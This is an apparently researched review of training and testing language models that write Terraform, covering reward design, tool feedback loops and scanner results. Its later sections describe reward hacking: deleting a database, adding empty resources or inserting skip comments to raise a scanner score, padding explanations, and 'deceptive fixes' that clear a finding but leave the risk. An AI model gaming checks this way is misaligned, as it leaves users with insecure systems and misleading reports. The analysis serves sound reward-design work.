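A reward can also be too easy to earn, because a model learns as little from a group of attempts that all succeed as from one in which all fail. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a small model to decide whether an access policy allows a request and to explain why. When the reward checked only the decision, the model was almost always right, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Its explanations didn't improve.

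### Staying close to the starting model

A model trained only to maximize the reward could drift towards strange configurations that happen to score well. To limit this, the algorithm keeps a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the *reference model*, and subtracts a penalty when the trained model diverges from it. *Integrating Performance Tools in Model Reasoning for GPU Kernel Optimization* (2025) describes this as typical when training language models with reinforcement learning. TerraFormer uses the model from its supervised stage as the reference.

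The penalty is a coefficient, β, multiplied by the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write `true` or `false` for some argument. If the new model writes `false` 60% of the time, the divergence for that choice is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. At 90%, it is about 0.37. Small changes therefore add very little penalty, while a large change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than the penalty.

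The penalty slows the model's progress towards better Terraform as much as its drift towards odd tricks, and it makes any bad habits from the reference model a little harder to remove.

### What the training achieved

Jana and colleagues tested the models on their own two test sets and on IaC-Eval, a benchmark of 458 tasks curated by people. A configuration counts as correct if the model's only attempt passes `validate`, `plan` and the whole intent policy. These are the results for the 14-billion-weight model:

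| Test | Measure | Before training | Supervised | Supervised and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IaC-Eval | Correct | 15.50% | 24.23% | 31.44% |
| IaC-Eval | Plan succeeds | 42.58% | 56.99% | 72.93% |
| TF-Gen | Correct | 6.39% | 11.93% | 18.04% |
| TF-Gen | Plan succeeds | 30.54% | 56.96% | 70.17% |
| TF-Mutn | Correct | 35.54% | 43.91% | 55.14% |
| TF-Mutn | Plan succeeds | 69.86% | 72.16% | 82.57% |

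Correctness doubled on IaC-Eval and nearly tripled on TF-Gen, and reinforcement learning contributed about as much as the supervised stage, or more. The 3-billion-parameter model improved too, and after both stages it beat the 14-billion-parameter model that had gone through neither on all three tests.

"Plan succeeds" is what Jana and colleagues call "deployability", though they didn't deploy the configurations.

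The table also suggests that reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to write configurations that Terraform could plan. Producing more of these accounted for nearly all of the gain on IaC-Eval. They were hardly any more likely to meet the request, with 42.5% correct after the supervised stage and 43.1% after reinforcement learning.

On the team's own tests that share did rise, from 21% to 26% on TF-Gen and from 61% to 67% on TF-Mutn. This may be because the same kind of model-written policy supplied the reward and scored the test. The model may have learned which details those policies tend to check, which would help less on IaC-Eval, where people curated the tasks. Another possible explanation is that the extra configurations that can be planned after reinforcement learning come from harder requests, which would lower the share on every test. The published totals are not enough to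 separate the two explanations.

A problem specific to TF-Gen is that its requests leave most details open, since the median test request is 46 words long and the median configuration is 138 lines. A policy written with the finished configuration in view may require details that the user never asked for. This could partly explain why even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which produced a successful plan for 79% of the requests, satisfied only 17% of the policies.

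For the changes in TF-Mutn, the reward tests the new configuration against the new policy. If the user asks for a second server and the model also removes the database's backups, the reward falls only if the policy mentions backups. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), a later paper on repairing configurations, criticises TerraFormer for lacking regression analysis, a check that a change didn't break something that used to work.

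#### Larger and newer models

The paper compares TerraFormer with 17 other models, each of which saw three examples before answering. These are the shares of correct configurations for the strongest three:

| Model | IaC-Eval | TF-Gen | TF-Mutn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 35.37% | 16.90% | 52.03% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.84% | 11.65% | 42.03% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.98% | 10.37% | 41.62% |
| TerraFormer, 14 billion weights | 31.44% | 18.04% | 55.14% |

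Jana and colleagues emphasise that their model outperforms models about 50 times its size. That ratio fits DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. But the developers of the other two models haven't published the models' sizes, and the paper lists them as unknown.

TerraFormer beat Claude Sonnet 3.7 on TF-Gen by 1.14 percentage points, or 8 tasks out of 704, which could easily be chance. TerraFormer had also trained on more than 150,000 examples from the same pipeline as the test. On IaC-Eval, where it had no such advantage, it came third, which is still impressive for a model small enough to run on a single graphics card. There is much stronger evidence that this training improves a model than that it makes the model better than the best large ones.

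Those large models date from early 2025, and newer ones score far higher. GPT-5.4 passed 62.4% of the 186 tasks in a modernised IaC-Eval on its first attempt. With several attempts and the tools' error messages, Jouini got 84.4% from GPT-4o and 62.9% from a Qwen model with only 7 billion weights. The tasks are different and the retries help a lot, so neither number is directly comparable with TerraFormer's 31.44%. But they raise the question of whether a small specialised model is still worth training. It may be for a company that can't send its configurations to an outside provider. Jana and colleagues haven't published a version of TerraFormer built on a newer base model.

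### Checkov wasn't in the reward

Jana and colleagues used Checkov and TFLint, a program that checks Terraform code for best practices, only to test the finished models, not to compute TerraFormer's reward.

The average Checkov pass rate on IaC-Eval still rose, from 58.89% before training to 65.00% after the supervised stage and 69.34% after reinforcement learning. On TF-Gen, it rose from 48.24% to 66.98%. The share of IaC-Eval configurations that passed TFLint rose from 96.94% to 100%, a range too narrow to distinguish the models well.

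Security scores rose even though training didn't reward them. Jana and colleagues credit the verified training data and the reward together, but they didn't run an experiment to separate their effects. The commercial model that repaired the files and wrote the alternatives may have added safer settings than the original authors used. Some of the intent policies may also contain security rules, since the team lists security practices among the things a policy can check. Or the trained model may have started writing different types of resource, which would change the set of checks that apply.

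Encouragingly, training on one signal didn't damage the other. But at a pass share of 69%, almost a third of the applicable checks still fail in an average configuration, and some of the weak models in the comparison had high pass shares while getting almost nothing right. The Checkov figures also don't show what would happen if Checkov were the reward, because training didn't reward TerraFormer for exploiting it.

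### Other attempts to train on tool results

TerraFormer has little company. Most other projects use the tools to choose training examples, or train on something simpler than a plan.

Kozachok, Bakaev and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation*, used scanners to filter training data. Kubernetes runs applications packaged in containers across many machines, and a manifest is the file that describes what it should run. A large model wrote manifests, and a program kept only those that passed a syntax check, a schema check, a few rules about how resources connect, and a minimal set of critical rules from the scanners Checkov and Trivy. The team then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight model on the manifests that passed.

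The best version passed all the checks on 183 of 200 test requests, which came from the same synthetic source as the training examples. Most of the improvement during the project came from a stricter prompt and a longer output limit, which raised the pass rate from 82% to 91% without retraining, whereas increasing the training set to 2,000 examples lowered it to 78.5%.

A filter on another model's output is simpler than a reward and harder to exploit, because the small model isn't trained to maximize a score. But the small model also gets no feedback on its own mistakes. This one tended to put a field in the wrong place, and the filter won't correct that unless someone notices the error and adds examples.

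*GenSIaC* (2025) also uses supervised fine-tuning, on a dataset meant to teach models to recognise and avoid security weaknesses in infrastructure code. In *IaC-DPO*, a Stanford project, Zhang and Gupta trained a model with 1.3 billion weights to edit GPT-4o's drafts. They trained it on pairs of answers to prefer the better one, a method that doesn't need a tool to score new attempts during training.

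Rallabandi (2024), in *InfraMind*, did use GRPO, on a model with only 0.5 billion weights. The reward gives 0.4 for valid resource declarations, 0.3 for the right resource types and 0.3 for proper structure. The model card reports 97.3% accuracy on 110 test requests, up from about 30% before training. That is far higher than TerraFormer's result, but a pass requires a score of only 0.6. This threshold seems to apply to the reward formula, in which case a configuration with entirely the wrong resources could pass with 0.7. The results are self-reported, and Rallabandi notes that the model doesn't validate its code against real infrastructure.

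Other developers have built training environments, which supply tasks and rewards for someone else's model. *Open Security Verifiers* includes one for checking configurations. *aws_rl_env* gives a model tasks in a simulated AWS account, where it runs commands instead of writing Terraform. The program resets the simulator before each task and scores the model as it works, and each hint the model requests cuts its final reward by 15%. Unlike a Terraform plan, a simulator lets the model see the effects of its commands, but the quality of the training is limited by how accurately the simulator reproduces AWS.

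A search for training runs from 2025 and 2026 found none that used Checkov, tfsec or Trivy in the reward for writing infrastructure code, though companies may well have done so privately.

Training on tool results would be easy to set up, but choosing the reward is hard. If the model earned a point only for a clean scan, it would rarely earn one. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), Checkov found no violations in 8.5% of the first configurations from Claude Opus 4 and 0.5% of those from GPT-5.4. At the 0.5% rate, a group of eight attempts would contain no clean scan about 96% of the time. Rewarding the share of scanner checks that pass would solve that problem, but it would also reward the model for blocking public access to the marketing bucket.

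The experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues gives some idea of what training on a flawed check can do, although their model explained access decisions and wrote no infrastructure code. Their program calculated exactly which facts determined each decision, so they could measure the true quality of every explanation while training on a worse reward. One flawed reward checked whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its answers, citing eight facts in one case where three were enough. Its reward reached 0.940 while the true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact measure instead raised the quality to an average of 0.871.

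They could have predicted the trouble before training, because they had already compared pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often each reward scored the worse one higher. The reward that encouraged padding did so about 21% of the time. A team that wants to train on Checkov could run the same test on pairs of configurations that its engineers have ranked, including a few with marketing buckets that are supposed to be public.

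## How well do models correct configurations when shown the tools' findings?

Feedback loops don't change a model's weights, but their results help in designing a reward because they show which failures a model can fix when given the tools' findings.

If a model corrects a wrong argument name as soon as it sees the error message, it probably also gets the name right on some of its first attempts, and training can reinforce those. If it can't fix the error even after seeing the message, correct attempts will be rare and training will have little to reinforce. If the test requires something the request never mentioned, the reward mostly measures luck.

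### Loops that only report errors

*Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation* (Palavalli and Santolucito, 2024) describes an early experiment with CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform. GPT-4o wrote five files for each of 33 requests, then received ten rounds of messages from cfn-lint, a program that checks CloudFormation files for invalid settings and poor practice. Palavalli and Santolucito ran the whole process six times.

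The number of errors across the 165 files fell quickly at first, then more slowly, and levelled off at about the fifth round. GPT-4o never fixed certain errors, and sometimes an attempted fix replaced one error with several new ones. After five rounds, the new errors roughly cancelled out the repairs. Palavalli and Santolucito also point out that an empty file would satisfy the schema.

In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) also deployed the files. Their system, IaCGen, checks a file's format, runs cfn-lint and then tries to build the infrastructure in a real AWS account. If a stage fails, the model gets the error along with the whole conversation so far. The team chose CloudFormation partly because AWS can use one operation to delete everything a file created, whereas a failed Terraform deployment can leave half-finished resources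 to clean up.

The DPIaC-Eval benchmark has 153 tasks covering 58 AWS services. On the first attempt, 30.2% of Claude 3.5's files and 26.8% of Claude 3.7's deployed. Both models reached 98% within 25 rounds of feedback. With automatic feedback alone, the six models in the study reached between 54.6% and 91.6% within ten rounds. The claim that all six passed 90% depends on extra advice from people, and the 98% figure may include such advice too.

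Deployment says little about the other two things the team measured. Only 25.2% of files matched the user's intent, and only 8.4% passed the security test, which used Checkov. IaCGen never showed the models a Checkov finding or told them that they had misread the request, so these low scores aren't evidence that models ignore such feedback. (The paper also mentions security compliance of over 70%. That is probably the share of individual checks passed rather than the share of files with a clean scan.)

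The same pattern appears in newer models. *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, 2026) tested 11 models on the 458 requests in IaC-Eval. Each model had up to five attempts and saw OpenTofu's validation errors, but no scanner findings. Some of the recent models produced valid files for 80–90% of requests, even complex ones, but the files typically had five to fifteen Checkov failures each. About 30% of the failures were medium or high severity.

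CodeLlama, one of the oldest and smallest models, had the fewest failed checks (2,227), and GPT-5-mini had the most (3,925). Newer models tend to write more resources, which leaves more for Checkov to flag, and Checkov skips files it can't parse. A reward that subtracted a point for each violation could therefore score the weaker model higher.

### Which errors can a model fix?

Jouini recorded the first stage at which each configuration failed, so his results show where feedback helps. He compared seven strategies on the 186 Terraform tasks in his benchmark. These are the results for a small Qwen model with 7 billion weights:

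| Strategy | Pass | Fail `validate` | Fail `plan` | Fail policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 26 | 144 | 7 | 9 |
| Documentation fetched once, before writing | 61 | 98 | 15 | 12 |
| Model looks up documentation through a tool | 79 | 82 | 10 | 15 |
| Model searches a database of documentation | 85 | 66 | 14 | 21 |
| Automatically chosen example, no lookup | 84 | 78 | 6 | 18 |
| Database search and automatically improved instructions | 99 | 57 | 11 | 19 |
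| Documentation lookup and up to three retries with error messages | 117 | 43 | 9 | 17 |

The last row shows the feedback loop, which has a pass rate of 62.9%. The model in this row can already look things up, so the fair comparison is with the 85 passes from database search, not the 26 with no help. Documentation added 59 passes, and error messages added another 32.

GPT-4o shows much the same split. Documentation raised its passes from 77 to 131, and retries raised them to 157, or 84.4%. Jouini turned off random sampling, so asking again without the error messages would have produced nearly the same answer. The messages therefore probably caused the gain from retries.

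*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) also found that retrieving similar solved tasks helped most models more than retries did. GPT-5 scored 54.90 with retrieval and 35.83 with retries. But the caption of the results table describes the column for the paper's own system as "placeholder values", so the paper is weak evidence for any claim.

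Most of the improvement in Jouini's study came from `validate`. With documentation, Qwen still had 66 failures at that stage, and retries cut them to 43. Many of those 43 came from arguments Qwen had made up, which caused 27 of its 69 remaining failures across all stages. If it writes `public_access` instead of `publicly_accessible`, the error message identifies the unexpected argument but doesn't include the right name, so a model that hasn't learned the name can only guess again. GPT-4o has learned the provider better, and only 2 of its 29 remaining failures came from made-up arguments.

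A reward has the same weakness to a greater degree, because a score of 0 doesn't even identify the bad line. Supervised fine-tuning or access to documentation would work better for this kind of error.

More retries wouldn't help much, because a model usually fixed an error as soon as it saw the message or didn't fix it at all. With GPT-4o, about 83% of tasks passed on the first or second attempt, while 16% used up all four. The extra attempts raised Qwen's average time per task from 36 seconds to 203.

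#### Carrying the lessons to the next task

Ordinary feedback helps a model only with the request it is working on. One of the seven strategies uses the GEPA optimiser to turn errors into lasting instructions. GPT-5.4 used the results of 80 trial runs to rewrite Qwen's instructions, adding rules such as the allowed password length for one type of cache user. Qwen's passes rose from 85 to 99 with no change to its weights.

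This looks like an alternative to training that needs little compute, but the test may have been too easy. The results cover 186 tasks, and the optimiser used 124 training tasks, exactly two-thirds of that number. The training tasks therefore seem likely to have come from the benchmark, in which case some of the gain comes from tasks the optimiser had already seen.

#### More policy failures can be good news

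GPT-4o's results contain an apparent step backwards:

| GPT-4o | Pass | Fail `validate` | Fail `plan` | Fail policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 77 | 76 | 15 | 18 |
| Documentation lookup | 131 | 27 | 19 | 9 |
| Documentation and retries | 157 | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| Documentation, retries and the text of the policy | 173 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Retries increased policy failures from 9 to 14 because 31 more configurations passed `validate` and `plan` and reached the policy check. Jouini calls this failure promotion. Anyone who tracked only policy failures during training could mistake this improvement for a decline.

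Some plan failures had little to do with the model. Four tasks involve AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs, and their configurations refer to a zip file that doesn't exist in the test environment. None of the single-attempt strategies solved them. In training, a reward like TerraFormer's would keep giving such configurations 0.5, no matter how good the Terraform was.

### Demands that the request never stated

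The last row of GPT-4o's table comes from an experiment separate from the seven strategies. To find out why 14 configurations still failed their intent policies after retries, Jouini showed GPT-4o the Rego text of each policy. Eleven of the 14 then passed.

In those 11 tasks, the policy required a particular name that the request didn't mention. For example, a policy might accept a bucket only if its label in the Terraform file is `example`, even though the label has no effect on how the bucket works. That policy would reject the earlier marketing bucket because it is labeled `site`.

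The other three failures were caused by faults in the benchmark. Two policies had contradictory requirements, and one checked for a value in the wrong place in the plan. So none of the 14 failures clearly happened because GPT-4o couldn't write Terraform.

Showing models the policy is not a fair way to test them, because they can tailor their configurations to it. Jouini warns against comparing the resulting 93.0% with his other scores. But the experiment is good for auditing a set of policies. If a configuration passes only once the model has read the policy, someone should check whether the request contained enough information to pass.

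This is worth doing before training. Suppose four attempts at a request are equally good, but only one gets the full reward because it happens to use the label `example`. GRPO then pushes the model away from three correct answers. At best, the model learns to label everything `example`. TerraFormer's model-written policies may contain similar requirements.

However, flaws in the benchmark don't explain every persistent failure. With retries, GPT-4o solved 95% of the tasks that mainly involve managed databases but only 56% of those about access permissions. Even with the policy text, it solved only 72% of the permissions tasks, which require the model to write a permissions document in JSON inside the Terraform file and connect it correctly to other resources.

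### Does it help to show the scanner's findings?

Unlike a hidden naming rule, a scanner's requirements appear in the messages the model receives. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* tested whether models can act on those messages, using 17 IaC-Eval requests about storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks. The study included a request only if six language models unanimously agreed that it was relevant to security.

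Each of seven models answered every request 30 times, five times for each of six prompt versions. The versions gave one of three levels of security advice, with or without an example. The researchers scanned only configurations that passed `validate`. A configuration passed Checkov if it failed no AWS checks, and passed Trivy if it had no findings of medium severity or higher. Each model then received the raw output of both scanners and had one chance to revise.

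| Model | Valid configurations, before → after | Pass Checkov, before → after | Pass Trivy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 410 → 346 | 8.5% → 20.8% | 56.8% → 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 401 → 341 | 0.5% → 10.0% | 42.9% → 39.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 435 → 355 | 0.5% → 2.8% | 17.7% → 61.4% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 397 → 171 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.5% → 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 249 → 53 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.2% → 5.7% |
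| CodeLlama 13B | 132 → 52 | 3.0% → 3.8% | 3.8% → 26.9% |
| Magicoder 7B | 108 → 38 | 0.0% → 2.6% | 0.9% → 13.2% |

The percentages from the two rounds are hard to compare because the rounds don't cover the same configurations. The paper says Claude's total dropped from 410 to 346 because 64 configurations had already passed both scanners and needed no revision. But 8.5% of 410 is only about 35, so at most 35 could have passed both. None of WizardCoder's 397 configurations passed Checkov, so all of them should have gone to revision, yet only 171 appear in the second round.

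The most likely explanation is that the other 226 files no longer passed `validate`. If so, WizardCoder broke more than half of its working files while trying to fix the security findings. If the missing files are counted as failures, its Trivy pass rate rose to about 18%, not 42%, and GPT-5.4's rose to about 50%, which is still a large improvement.

The counts also suggest a real loss in Claude's Trivy score, although the paper attributes the fall to the changed set. About 233 of Claude's original configurations passed Trivy. Even without the 35 that might have skipped revision, at least 198 passed before revision, and only about 172 passed afterwards. Gemini's count fell from at least 170 to about 133. While fixing the problems Checkov reported, both models seem to have broken things that had passed Trivy, or made the file invalid.

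#### Why were Checkov's findings harder to fix?

The researchers think the difference comes from the kind of change each scanner's findings require. A Trivy finding has a severity and identifies a specific resource, so a model can often fix it in place. Many Checkov findings require new resources or a different design. The most common Checkov failures in the study concerned bucket event notifications, cross-region bucket replication, and network traffic logs. To fix a replication failure, the model has to add another bucket and set up replication between the two.

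That's plausible, but the tools' pass criteria also differ. A model that fixes nine out of ten Checkov findings still fails, while low-severity findings don't count against it in Trivy. The researchers didn't report how many findings each revision removed, which would have made the results look different. They also didn't test whether models would do better with Checkov's findings rewritten in Trivy's style.

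Even with feedback, few configurations would earn a reward that requires a Checkov scan with no findings, and some repairs clear a finding without removing the risk.

#### Advice before or after writing

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* also reports scores for Claude of 23.1% on Checkov and 92.5% on Trivy. These come from first attempts with the most detailed prompt, which listed the scanners' check identifiers and the settings they require, not from corrections made after feedback. The version in the proceedings of SBSeg, a Brazilian security conference, has the same scores and the same before-and-after table.

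The proceedings version adds the identifier for "Claude Opus 4", `claude-opus-4-5`, so the model was probably the later Claude Opus 4.5. It also reports that CodeLlama reached a length limit in 32.7% of its outputs, which may explain some of its invalid files.

For Claude, detailed advice in advance seems to have worked at least as well as scanner findings afterwards. GPT-5.4 did better with feedback, after which its Trivy pass rate was 61.4%, compared with only 16.4% with the most detailed prompt. The detailed prompt led it to attempt more elaborate designs, such as encrypted network logs, and it often connected the resources incorrectly.

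### When a revision undoes earlier progress

In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) measured how often a revision breaks something that used to pass. They gave the 458 IaC-Eval requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large with various prompts and settings. After each version, the model received errors from `terraform validate` and Checkov, for up to five rounds of repair. This produced 5,968 sequences of versions, in which they tracked 30 Checkov checks.

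They define a regression as a check that passes in one version and fails in the next, but one check can apply to several resources. If two buckets are encrypted and a revision leaves only one encrypted, the encryption check then passes for one bucket and fails for the other. They include this in their inclusive count of regressions but not in their strict count, which requires the check to pass for every resource before the revision and fail for every resource after it.

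| Count | Sequences with a regression | Revisions with a regression |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 13.8% | 24.8% |
| Strict | 3.3% | 5.2% |

Agyekum and Santos treat the strict figure as the defensible estimate and call most of the other cases measurement artefacts. Some certainly are. For example, if one bucket was encrypted and another wasn't, the inclusive count records a regression even when the revision changes neither. But the strict count misses some cases where a bucket did lose its encryption. The true rate is probably between the two, and finding it would require tracking each resource separately.

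The figures for revisions are also more relevant to a feedback loop than the lower ones for sequences. Many sequences ended before they had two scanned versions to compare, so they could not show a regression. Among the 4,440 revisions with Checkov results before and after the change, between one in twenty and one in four broke a check that had passed.

#### What the best score so far leaves out

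Studies of feedback loops often report the best score up to each round. This number can't go down, whatever the model does. Suppose the company's server and database go through four rounds, and a scanner applies five checks:

| Check | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database is private | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Database is encrypted | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
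| Database has backups | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Server's disk is encrypted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Network keeps traffic logs | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| **Share passed in this round** | 40% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| **Best share so far** | 40% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

In round 4, the model finally adds the logs, but it also rewrites the database block and gets two settings wrong. The best score stays at 80%, although the newest configuration exposes the company's records to the internet. That score is accurate only if the program saves the round 3 version and uses it instead of the latest one.

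Even the share for each round can hide a regression. If round 4 had kept the backups, it would have gained the logs and lost only the private database. Both rounds would have scored 80%, even though round 4's configuration would have been much more dangerous. A program has to compare the individual checks to detect the difference.

In Agyekum and Santos's experiment, the average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% in the first version to 83.4% after four repairs, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. Successful sequences stopped early and left the harder ones behind, so the drop alone isn't strong evidence that the fifth repair made configurations worse. Almost all the gain had come by the third repair, and they recommend stopping there.

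#### Large rewrites do most of the damage

Revisions with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. In 79% of the inclusive cases, the model had added, removed or reorganised whole resources. For example, it might rebuild the network to fix one finding and omit a firewall setting from the previous version. An automatic comparison of the files identified these causes, and nobody checked them by hand.

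In 36.6% of the inclusive regressions, the check passed again in a later round, usually the next one, so a loop that stopped at the first regression would often stop too early. Agyekum and Santos also report that checks flipped back and forth in 28.5% of sequences. That's hard to reconcile with regressions in only 13.8%, since a check can't flip back and forth without regressing at least once.

Both models date from 2024, each setup ran only once, and some sequences may mix versions from separate runs. Newer models might make smaller edits, but the drops in Claude's and Gemini's Trivy scores suggest that the problem persists.

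One cause may be that the feedback lists the failed checks but not the ones that already pass. Agyekum and Santos suggest warning the model when it breaks a check, or preventing it from changing the parts that pass, but they haven't tested either idea. A developer who trains a model on several rounds of revision could also base the reward on the final version and subtract points for each check that passed earlier and now fails. A reward based on the best round would not penalize the model for exposing the database in round 4.

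## How can a configuration score better without being safer?

A reward based on the final version of a configuration is still only as good as its checks. A scanner rule tests something a program can read in a file, which is rarely the exact property the rule's author cared about.

For example, Checkov's rule `CKV_AWS_374` requires websites on CloudFront, AWS's content delivery network, to restrict visitors by country. The rule is presumably meant to keep out attackers from places where a company has no customers. Judging by the rule's description, a website that blocks only one country would pass, even if no attacks come from there. Another rule, `CKV_AWS_338`, requires AWS to keep the entries in a log group for at least a year, but a log group that no program writes to can pass.

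An engineer who wants a safe website has little reason to do either of these things. But a training algorithm raises the score the program computes, and a pointless pass adds as much to that score as a useful one. Researchers call the result *reward hacking*, and it doesn't require intent from the model.

### Deleting the database

Suppose a model's answer to the company's request passes 20 of the 30 Checkov checks that apply, a pass share of 67%. Twelve of those checks apply to the database, which passes 4 and fails 8. A short database block could plausibly fail that many, because Checkov has rules about query logging, performance monitoring and the encryption of the monitoring data.

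If the model leaves out the database, the configuration passes 16 of 18 checks, or 89%. This raises the score by 22 points, even though the company has nowhere to store its records.

Removing a resource raises the pass share whenever that resource's own share is below the configuration's. The database passes only 4 of its 12 checks, or 33%, so removing it raises the configuration's share. Adding resources with a higher share also raises it. If the model keeps the database but adds harmless resources that bring 20 passes and no failures, such as empty log groups, the configuration passes 40 of 50 checks, or 80%, even though all ten original failures remain.

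Real repairs can score higher than these tricks, but only if they are thorough. Fixing seven of the database's eight failures gives 27 out of 30, or 90%, slightly more than deleting the database. Fixing six gives 87%, slightly less. If the model deletes the database and also adds the harmless resources, it gets 36 out of 38, or 95%, which is more than it would get for fixing all eight failures.

Here is what GRPO would do with four such attempts if the reward were the pass share. The advantages are in percentage points:

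| Attempt | Checks passed | Pass share | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original configuration | 20 of 30 | 66.7% | −11.4 |
| Fixes three database failures | 23 of 30 | 76.7% | −1.4 |
| Adds harmless resources | 40 of 50 | 80.0% | +1.9 |
| Leaves out the database | 16 of 18 | 88.9% | +10.8 |

Training would push the model away from the only attempt that made the database safer.

### What other rewards would encourage

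A developer could replace the pass share with a stricter reward. For example, they could reward only a clean scan, subtract points for each failure according to its severity, or give the pass share if the configuration satisfies the intent policy and 0 otherwise.

To compare them, suppose three of the ten failures are serious and subtract 5 points each: the database has no encryption, it has no backups, and the website's bucket allows public access. The other seven are minor and subtract 1 point each. The repair in the second row below fixes the encryption, the backups and one minor failure.

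| Version | Pass share | Clean scan? | Severity penalty (lower is better) | Pass share, if the intent policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original configuration | 67% | No | 22 | 67% |
| Fixes three database failures | 77% | No | 11 | 77% |
| Leaves out the database | 89% | No | 6 | 0% |
| Adds harmless resources | 80% | No | 22 | 80% |
| Locks the website's bucket | 70% | No | 17 | 0% |
| Suppresses all ten failures | 100% | Yes | 0 | 100% |

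In the last row, the model adds ten skip comments, so Checkov reports 20 passes and no failures.

A reward given only for a clean scan gives no credit for the partial repair. The model also can't earn it honestly while doing what the company asked, because the working website fails a check. It can earn the reward by locking the bucket and fixing everything else, by suppressing the failures, or by writing an empty file, which has no failures.

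The severity penalty removes the incentive to add harmless resources, since extra passes don't offset failures. But leaving out the database still scores better than improving it, and an empty file gets the best possible score. Blocking public access to the website also improves the score as much as encrypting the company's records.

Requiring the intent policy to pass works best of the three because the policy catches both the missing database and the locked bucket, but it doesn't prevent skip comments or harmless additions. It also gives the model an incentive to drop anything useful that the policy doesn't check for. If the model's first design includes a separate bucket for backups, and that bucket fails several checks, deleting it raises the score.

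This kind of reward would also be hard to learn from at first, because most attempts would fail the policy and score 0. A developer could avoid that by keeping TerraFormer's partial credit for earlier stages and adding the scanner's score only for configurations that pass the policy.

### High pass shares from weak models

Real results also show pass shares and correctness coming apart. These are three of the models that Jana and colleagues compared on TF-Gen:

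| Model | Correct | Average Checkov pass share |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.70% | 65.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.90% | 55.49% |
| TerraFormer, 14 billion weights | 18.04% | 66.98% |

Mistral-7B, a small open model, got about 19 of the 704 requests right, and Claude got about 119, but Mistral had the higher Checkov pass share. Mistral's share was also almost the same as TerraFormer's, although TerraFormer was correct nearly seven times as often as Mistral.

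Mistral may write fewer resources, as older models tend to, but the averages alone can't confirm that. The comparison shows that a model can have a high pass share while failing nearly every request. But nobody had trained Mistral to pass Checkov's checks, so the comparison doesn't show that training on the pass share would produce such a model, though that training wouldn't rule one out.

### When the finding disappears but the risk may not

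Repairs offer a more direct test, because a scanner has already identified a problem and a person can check whether it is gone. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) ran this test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Each model received a Terraform file and one Checkov finding, and had one attempt to fix it. It was instructed to leave unrelated resources alone. The team collected 96 repairs per model. In 28 of them, the original file contained a single, deliberately inserted fault. The other 68 used files from TerraDS, the collection of public code that TerraFormer also used.

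The team then applied five tests, which they call layers. The first checks whether the targeted finding is gone, and the second checks whether Checkov reports no failures at all. The third and fourth are `terraform validate` and `terraform plan`. The fifth checks whether the new plan can be compared with one from before the repair.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
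| Targeted finding gone | 83.3% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Clean scan | 10.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| `validate` succeeds | 90.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| `plan` succeeds | 39.6% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| Plans comparable | 38.5% | 42.7% | 47.0% |

Alsaid and colleagues treat the fall from 83.3% to 10.4% as central evidence that clearing one finding is a poor measure of success, but it's weaker evidence than it looks because they told the models to fix only one finding. A file with six problems would still have five after a perfect repair, so the 10.4% mostly reflects the files that the models started with.

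#### The planning environment

The low share of successful plans also has a cause outside the models. The team ran `terraform plan` with made-up credentials and no contact with AWS. For Gemini, 24 of the 28 files with inserted faults produced a plan, but only 14 of the 68 real-world files did. Terraform couldn't plan many of the real-world files even before the repair, because it couldn't set up the providers they needed.

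The team then added supporting files and settings, which they call scaffolding. The number of real-world repairs that reached the fifth layer rose from 14 (21%) to 45 (66%). This change to the test environment tripled the measured success rate without improving the model.

Files like these would have the same effect in training as the missing zip file in Jouini's Lambda tasks, because no answer could get past the plan stage. Before training, a developer can run `plan` on each original or reference configuration and set aside the ones that fail.

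#### The ten suspicious repairs

People judged the 37 Gemini repairs that reached the fifth layer. All 23 repairs to files with inserted faults removed the risk. Of the 14 repairs to real-world files, 3 removed the risk, 1 didn't clear the finding, and 10 cleared the finding but left the risk in place.

Alsaid and colleagues call these ten "deceptive fixes". The term describes their effect on someone reading the scan, because the team had no record of the model's reasoning and found no evidence of intent to deceive. They report 9 such fixes out of 14 for GPT-4o and 8 out of 14 for Claude.

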